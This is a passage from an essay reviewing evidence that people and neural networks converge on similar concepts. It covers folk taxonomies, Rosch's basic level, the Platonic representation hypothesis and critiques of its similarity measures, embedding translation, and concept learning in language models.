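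Ruthenis's more careful claim, that every useful concept clearly belongs to one side, is easier to defend. "Mammal" depends on descent from a particular population, while "agent" doesn't on any of the definitions above. Adding intermediate levels doesn't remove this difference in what makes something an instance of each concept. But the claim still has exceptions. "Animal" has a definition on each side, and "vertebrate wing" requires both a shared history and a shared function. Such exceptions might matter little for Ruthenis's purpose of removing concepts about the real world from an AI system, because he could remove the doubtful ones too.

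It is less clear whether useful concepts are scarce between the two sides. We could test this by simulating Ruthenis's thought experiment with the genetic algorithm, adding one condition at a time and measuring how much more each lets us predict about the organisms that evolve. Steady improvement would support a continuum, while a few large improvements separated by long stretches of small ones would support a gap.

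## Do different minds in fact arrive at the same abstractions?

A simulation of evolution might show which concepts would be useful, but not which ones minds actually use. To find out, researchers have compared how people from different cultures categorize things and, more recently, the inner workings of neural networks trained on different data.

### Names for plants and animals

When the biologist Ernst Mayr collected birds in the mountains of New Guinea in the 1920s, he distinguished 137 species. The local people had 136 names for them, because they used one name for two species that look very alike. The anthropologist Brent Berlin and two botanists later compared 471 plant names used by the Tzeltal Maya of southern Mexico with the species that botanists recognise. About 60% of the names each matched one species, more than a third covered several species, and only about 4% covered just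 part of a species.

This is good evidence of shared concepts, because neither side had learned its categories from the other. They probably agreed partly because birds of different species rarely interbreed, which leaves few intermediate forms. But Mayr and his hosts also had the same kind of eyes and brain. Agreement is weaker higher up the hierarchy. For example, the Kalam, another people of New Guinea, don't class the cassowary, a large flightless bird, with the other birds.

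### The basic level

In the 1970s the psychologist Eleanor Rosch and her colleagues asked Americans to list what the members of various categories have in common. People could think of little for "furniture", a lot for "chair", and hardly anything more for "kitchen chair". They also identified pictures fastest at the middle level, which Rosch called the basic level. Children learn the names at this level first, and say "dog" before "animal" or "spaniel".

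Learning that a piece of furniture is a chair therefore lets someone predict many more things about it, while learning that it is a kitchen chair adds few further predictions. This unevenness is some evidence that everyday hierarchies have distinct levels.

The basic level isn't the same for everyone, though. Rosch's group expected it to include "maple" and "trout", as Berlin's work suggested, but for their participants it was "tree" and "fish". In later experiments, dog experts identified a dog's breed about as quickly as they identified the animal as a dog, so experience affects which level people use most.

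Knowledge of nature may have less effect on which levels people recognise. John Coley, Douglas Medin and Scott Atran asked Itza' Maya in Guatemala and American students how far they would generalise a fact about one plant or animal. Both groups favoured categories such as "oak" and "trout", although the students knew much less about nature.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

A neural network turns each picture or sentence into a long list of numbers, called a representation or embedding, that can be treated as the coordinates of a point in space. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on the same statistical model of reality. This resembles Wentworth's convergence claim but concerns whole representations instead of single concepts.

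The individual numbers in two networks need not correspond, so Huh and colleagues compared which items are close together in each network. They took captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each one, they used a vision model to find the ten most similar pictures and a language model to find the ten most similar captions. The score is the average share of items that appear in both lists.

Language models that predicted text better also had representations more similar to those of vision models. In a comparison of 78 vision models, those that performed well on many tasks had more similar representations than the weaker ones did. Huh and colleagues suggest that this is because fewer representations are good enough for many tasks than for a few.

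The scores were low, however. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on 1,024 pairs with the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA. The score was 0.135, meaning the two lists of ten had 1.35 items in common on average. Chance alone would give about 0.1 items, so the match is real but far from complete.

### How a similarity score can mislead

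Another common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the similarities between all pairs of inputs and gives a score from 0 to 1. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that such scores tend to rise with network size, even if the networks have nothing in common.

One reason is width, the number of values a representation has for each input. If two unrelated representations of n inputs consist of random numbers and have width d, their CKA score is about d/(n + d). With 1,024 inputs, they would score about 0.5 at a width of 1,024 and 0.8 at 4,096. Real networks don't spread their information so evenly, so the effect on them is smaller.

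The other reason is depth. Researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the score of the best match. Deeper networks have more pairs of layers, so that score is more likely to be high by chance.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects in three steps:

1. Calculate the score s for the real pairs of pictures and captions, including the choice of the best layers.
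2. Shuffle the captions among the pictures and repeat the whole calculation many times.
3. Find the level τ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. The corrected score is (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ.

After the correction, the correlation between vision-language CKA scores and the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for the neighbour score stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks increasingly share neighbours but not the overall arrangement of points. They named this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, after Plato's student Aristotle.

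The correction can also mislead. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the pair of layers with the highest chance score sets the level τ. If that chance score grows faster with model size than the real score, the correction removes or reverses the trend. In the LLaMA-1 family, the correction changed the correlation between model size and CKA score from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues compared layers at a fixed depth rather than the best-matching layers, the corrected trend kept its original direction. The test included only three sizes of LLaMA-1, so this result is weak evidence by itself, but two of the three other families also lost most of their trend.

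Even the neighbour score depends on seemingly minor choices. When Shi and colleagues changed how they rescaled representations from the BLOOMZ family before comparing them, the correlation between model size and neighbour score went from 0.84 to −0.92, and the correlation between size and CKA went from 0.70 to −1. They consider it an open question whether networks are converging on the same overall arrangement. Their results also suggest caution about the claim that larger networks increasingly share neighbours.

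### Where pictures and words diverge

Koepke and colleagues also enlarged the collection from 1,024 pictures to 15 million, and the neighbour score for DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In a small collection, the item most similar to a picture of a car may be any other car. In a large one, the vision model's closest match is a car in the same pose, while the language model's is a caption about the same make of car.

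Scores for two vision models or two language models stayed much higher, between 0.35 and 0.62. The score for pictures and captions was also stable when each neighbour list was kept at 1% of the collection. Koepke and colleagues concluded that vision and language models share broad categories but organise the details differently.

Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the fall to a change of scale, because the ten nearest neighbours in a larger collection are closer together and harder to match. This explanation is compatible with the two kinds of model differing in the details, but it means the fall is not evidence against shared broad categories.

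Captions leave out much of what a picture shows, which might explain the difference. To test this, Koepke and colleagues used an AI model to write captions of up to 500 words for pictures from ImageNet, a large collection sorted into 1,000 classes. Agreement stopped improving once captions reached about 100 to 250 words. They then used each model to rank all pairs of pictures by similarity. The rankings of two vision models had a correlation of at least 0.82, while correlations between vision and language models were only 51–58% of the level between vision models.

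Most of the agreement came from a few broad patterns. The correlation between vision and language rankings was 0.75 with only the three strongest patterns in each representation, and fell to 0.55 when the weaker patterns were included. Pairs of vision models still agreed with the weaker patterns included, so those patterns are not just noise.

One result fits this account less well. Within single ImageNet classes, a vision model and a language model agreed 77–85% as much as two vision models did. The share was similar for the averages of whole classes, at about 84% (a correlation of 0.79, compared with 0.94 for the least similar pair of vision models). However, ImageNet's classes include more than a hundred breeds of dog, so they don't cleanly separate broad categories from details.

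Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models to see whether the original trend had continued. Newer models that do better on tests of reasoning and knowledge did not match DINOv2 as well as the earlier trend predicted. The trend partly continued when the researchers ranked models by simpler tests of language prediction and common sense.

### Translation without a dictionary

If two networks arrange the same things in the same way, it should be possible to match the arrangements without knowing which points correspond. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, did this for models that turn passages of text into vectors. They trained a translator on a million passages embedded by one model and a million different passages embedded by another. The translator had to meet three main requirements:

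1. Its translations must be hard to distinguish from the second model's real vectors.
2. Translating a vector there and back must return roughly the original.
3. Passages that are similar before translation must still be similar afterwards.

The researchers then translated the vectors of new passages and looked for the closest match among 8,192 vectors from the second model. For models built on different base networks, the closest match was the right passage 82–100% of the time. Without translation, the success rate was close to zero. This is the strongest evidence here that separately trained networks can share a detailed arrangement, since the translator had no information about which passages matched.

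The translator worked less well on unfamiliar material. On medical records, the success rate for models with different base networks was between 1% and 60%. It was between zero and 72% for translations to or from CLIP, a model trained on both pictures and text. The translator had learned from questions and Wikipedia passages, so these failures don't necessarily mean that the models' arrangements differ. The method is also fragile. In one test, removing any of its main components reduced the success rate from 91% to zero.

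*Platonic Reasoning* (2026) extends the idea to other types of data. It connects a model trained on, say, images to a text model by fitting one linear map to only ten matched examples. But the text model learns from passages that a language model has rewritten, following instructions such as to imagine the scene behind the text. Some of the alignment therefore comes from training designed to produce it.

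### Do language models learn general classes first?

Rosch's work suggests that children start in the middle of a hierarchy and work outwards. Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, studied the order in which a small language model, GPT-2, learns verbs. Their classes included verbs of giving, such as "give" and "sell", and verbs of motion, such as "go" and "walk". Both kinds can come before "to the", but a recipient usually follows "gave it to the", while a place usually follows "walked to the".

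Jian and Manning compared the words that GPT-2 predicted after each verb at many points during training. For one pair of verb classes, predictions began to differ between the classes about 50 training steps before they differed among verbs within each class. For another pair, verbs like "meet" and verbs like "spray", both differences appeared at the same time. In a simple model that only counted words, the differences between individual verbs appeared first. Jian and Manning concluded that GPT-2 tends to form abstractions early.

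In *Exemplars in Disguise*, Houghton and Kapatsinski (2026) replied that a learner with no abstractions can produce the same order. Their simulated learner stores each verb separately and moves its predictions smoothly from complete ignorance to the right answer, yet classes still appeared first in 85% of 5,400 runs.

They trace this to a difference between the two tests. The test for classes checks only whether verbs from different classes differ more than verbs from the same class, while the test for single verbs requires the difference to exceed a fixed size, 0.01 in the simulations. If verbs in the same class differ by 0.001 and verbs in different classes by 0.002, for example, the model passes the first test and fails the second. A memorising learner that reacted strongly to its first few examples showed the opposite order.

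The reply shows that we can't tell from the order of learning whether a network uses abstractions. But Houghton and Kapatsinski built classes into their simulated data, and most of the exceptions occurred when those classes were weak. So it remains plausible that broad distinctions tend to appear first because they are prominent in the data.

Andrew Saxe, James McClelland and Surya Ganguli gave a mathematical reason for this in 2019. Suppose a simple two-layer network learns one fact shared by canaries and salmon, one shared by oaks and roses, and one unique to each of the four. In the resulting table of facts, the distinction between animals and plants has a strength of √3, or about 1.7, while the distinction between canaries and salmon has a strength of 1. Learning time is roughly inversely proportional to strength, so the network learns to separate animals from plants in about 58% of the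 time it takes to separate canaries from salmon.

### Learning what categories are like

Children also learn general facts about categories. After seeing several balls and several cups, a child may work out that things with the same name usually have the same shape, and apply this to a new word. Psychologists call such a general fact an overhypothesis, or second-order generalisation. *Towards a universal language of concepts* (Parab, 2026) cites evidence that nine-month-old babies can form these generalisations from very few examples.

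Cacioli (2026), in *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction*, tested whether small language models do the same. The models learned from made-up sentences such as "A blicket is a mundi zeppo frell thing", in which every blicket had the same shape but colours and textures varied. Cacioli fixed the hypotheses in advance and trained 120 models under eight conditions. Every model could pick the right shape over a wrong one for a familiar noun, but with new nouns the models scored 50–54%, about what guessing would give.

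However, this result may be weak evidence about generalisation. As Cacioli describes the main test, the model gets a new noun and must choose between two shapes. A learner that knows shape defines categories still can't know which shape a new noun refers to, so even a perfect learner would score 50% unless it first saw an example of the new category.

In one condition of another, more informative test, some categories shared a texture instead of a shape. The models chose the right texture 98–100% of the time when they saw the usual sentence pattern, but only 14–24% of the time when they saw the noun alone. They seem to have learned the sentence pattern rather than what kind of category the noun named. The largest model had about 26 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, so larger models might behave differently.

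### Hierarchies inside networks

If a network represents a hierarchy, the positions of its points should reflect it. In 2024 Kiho Park and colleagues reported that in Google's Gemma language model, the direction that represents "animal" was nearly perpendicular to the change that turns "animal" into "mammal". That change resembles one of Ruthenis's abstraction factors, which contains only what must be added to the concept above. But perpendicular directions are weak evidence of a hierarchy, because in a space of 2,000 dimensions two random directions are usually nearly perpendicular.

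Comparing networks tests this more directly. The minimum spanning tree of a set of points is the shortest set of links that connects them all. Cutting its longest links divides the points into groups, and cutting more links divides those groups, so the tree contains a hierarchy. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) argues that networks increasingly share relations of this kind even when the distances between their points differ.

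Shi and colleagues examined the trees of 136 pairs of vision and language models. About 88% of the links that both trees shared joined a point to its nearest neighbour. The remaining links connect small groups of points to each other and form the upper levels of the hierarchy. These links matched more often than chance in at least 93% of pairs, but did not clearly match better in larger models. Vision and language models therefore seem to share some of the upper hierarchy, but there is no good evidence that they are converging on all of it.

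Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, studied what makes a concept consistent within one network. If a network represents red and blue squares and circles, the change from circle to square might be the same for both colours or different for each. Their score is 1 if the two changes point in exactly the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. In a simple linear network, training ends with a score of

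(1 − √(ab)) / (1 + √(ab)).

Here a measures how strongly shape and colour are mixed in the network's input, relative to the strength of shape alone, and b measures the same thing in the output it learns to produce. If both are 0.25, the final score is 0.6. If either is zero, the score is 1. A network can therefore learn a consistent concept either because the concept is already separate in its input or because the task requires it, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

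### The shared-data objection

Nearly all these networks learned from photographs and text made by people. People mostly photograph things between the size of an insect and a mountain, and they write about what interests them. Two networks might therefore match because both learned human categories, even if a mind with other data would use different ones. Many of the networks also share a basic design and training method.

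The comparison of vision and language models reduces this problem only a little, because people wrote the original captions about the pictures. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the related difficulty that measures based on how representations vary together can't determine what a representation is about. A network that has seen dogs only in photographs may represent "dog" or "photograph that people would label 'dog'", and the representation would have the same neighbours either way.

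Yang and colleagues found that concept directions become more consistent at later stages of the macaque visual system, as their theory predicts for deeper networks. Monkeys don't learn from captions, so this makes it less likely that such directions depend on human language. But monkeys and people have similar eyes and brains, and experimenters choose the pictures that the monkeys see.

Wentworth's simulated network used no human data, but it tested whether a system has compact summaries, not whether different learners find them. Training networks on smell and echolocation, as Bosch and colleagues suggested, would be a stronger test, as long as people did not select the data for their own purposes. If those networks still shared concepts with each other and with people, human data could not be the main reason for the overlap.

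### Everyday objects and recurring abstractions

Most of this evidence, including Mayr's birds, Rosch's chairs and the pictures in ImageNet, concerns everyday objects. It can show whether minds share concepts such as "dog", but not "market" or "agent". It also doesn't show whether one mind would recognise the same structure in two unlike systems, because the tests give both minds the same or matching items.

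The text translator covers a wider range of subjects, including trade and government. But its main test is whether it can find a particular passage, and it might pass by recognising the topic, without having any general concept of a market.

The verb classes come closer to recurring abstractions. A person can give a book to a friend and a bank can give a loan to a company, so the idea of a recipient applies to very different things. Jian and Manning found that GPT-2's predictions reflect this idea early in training. But they studied only one type of network, trained on English text, so their results can't show whether a mind without human language would form the same class.
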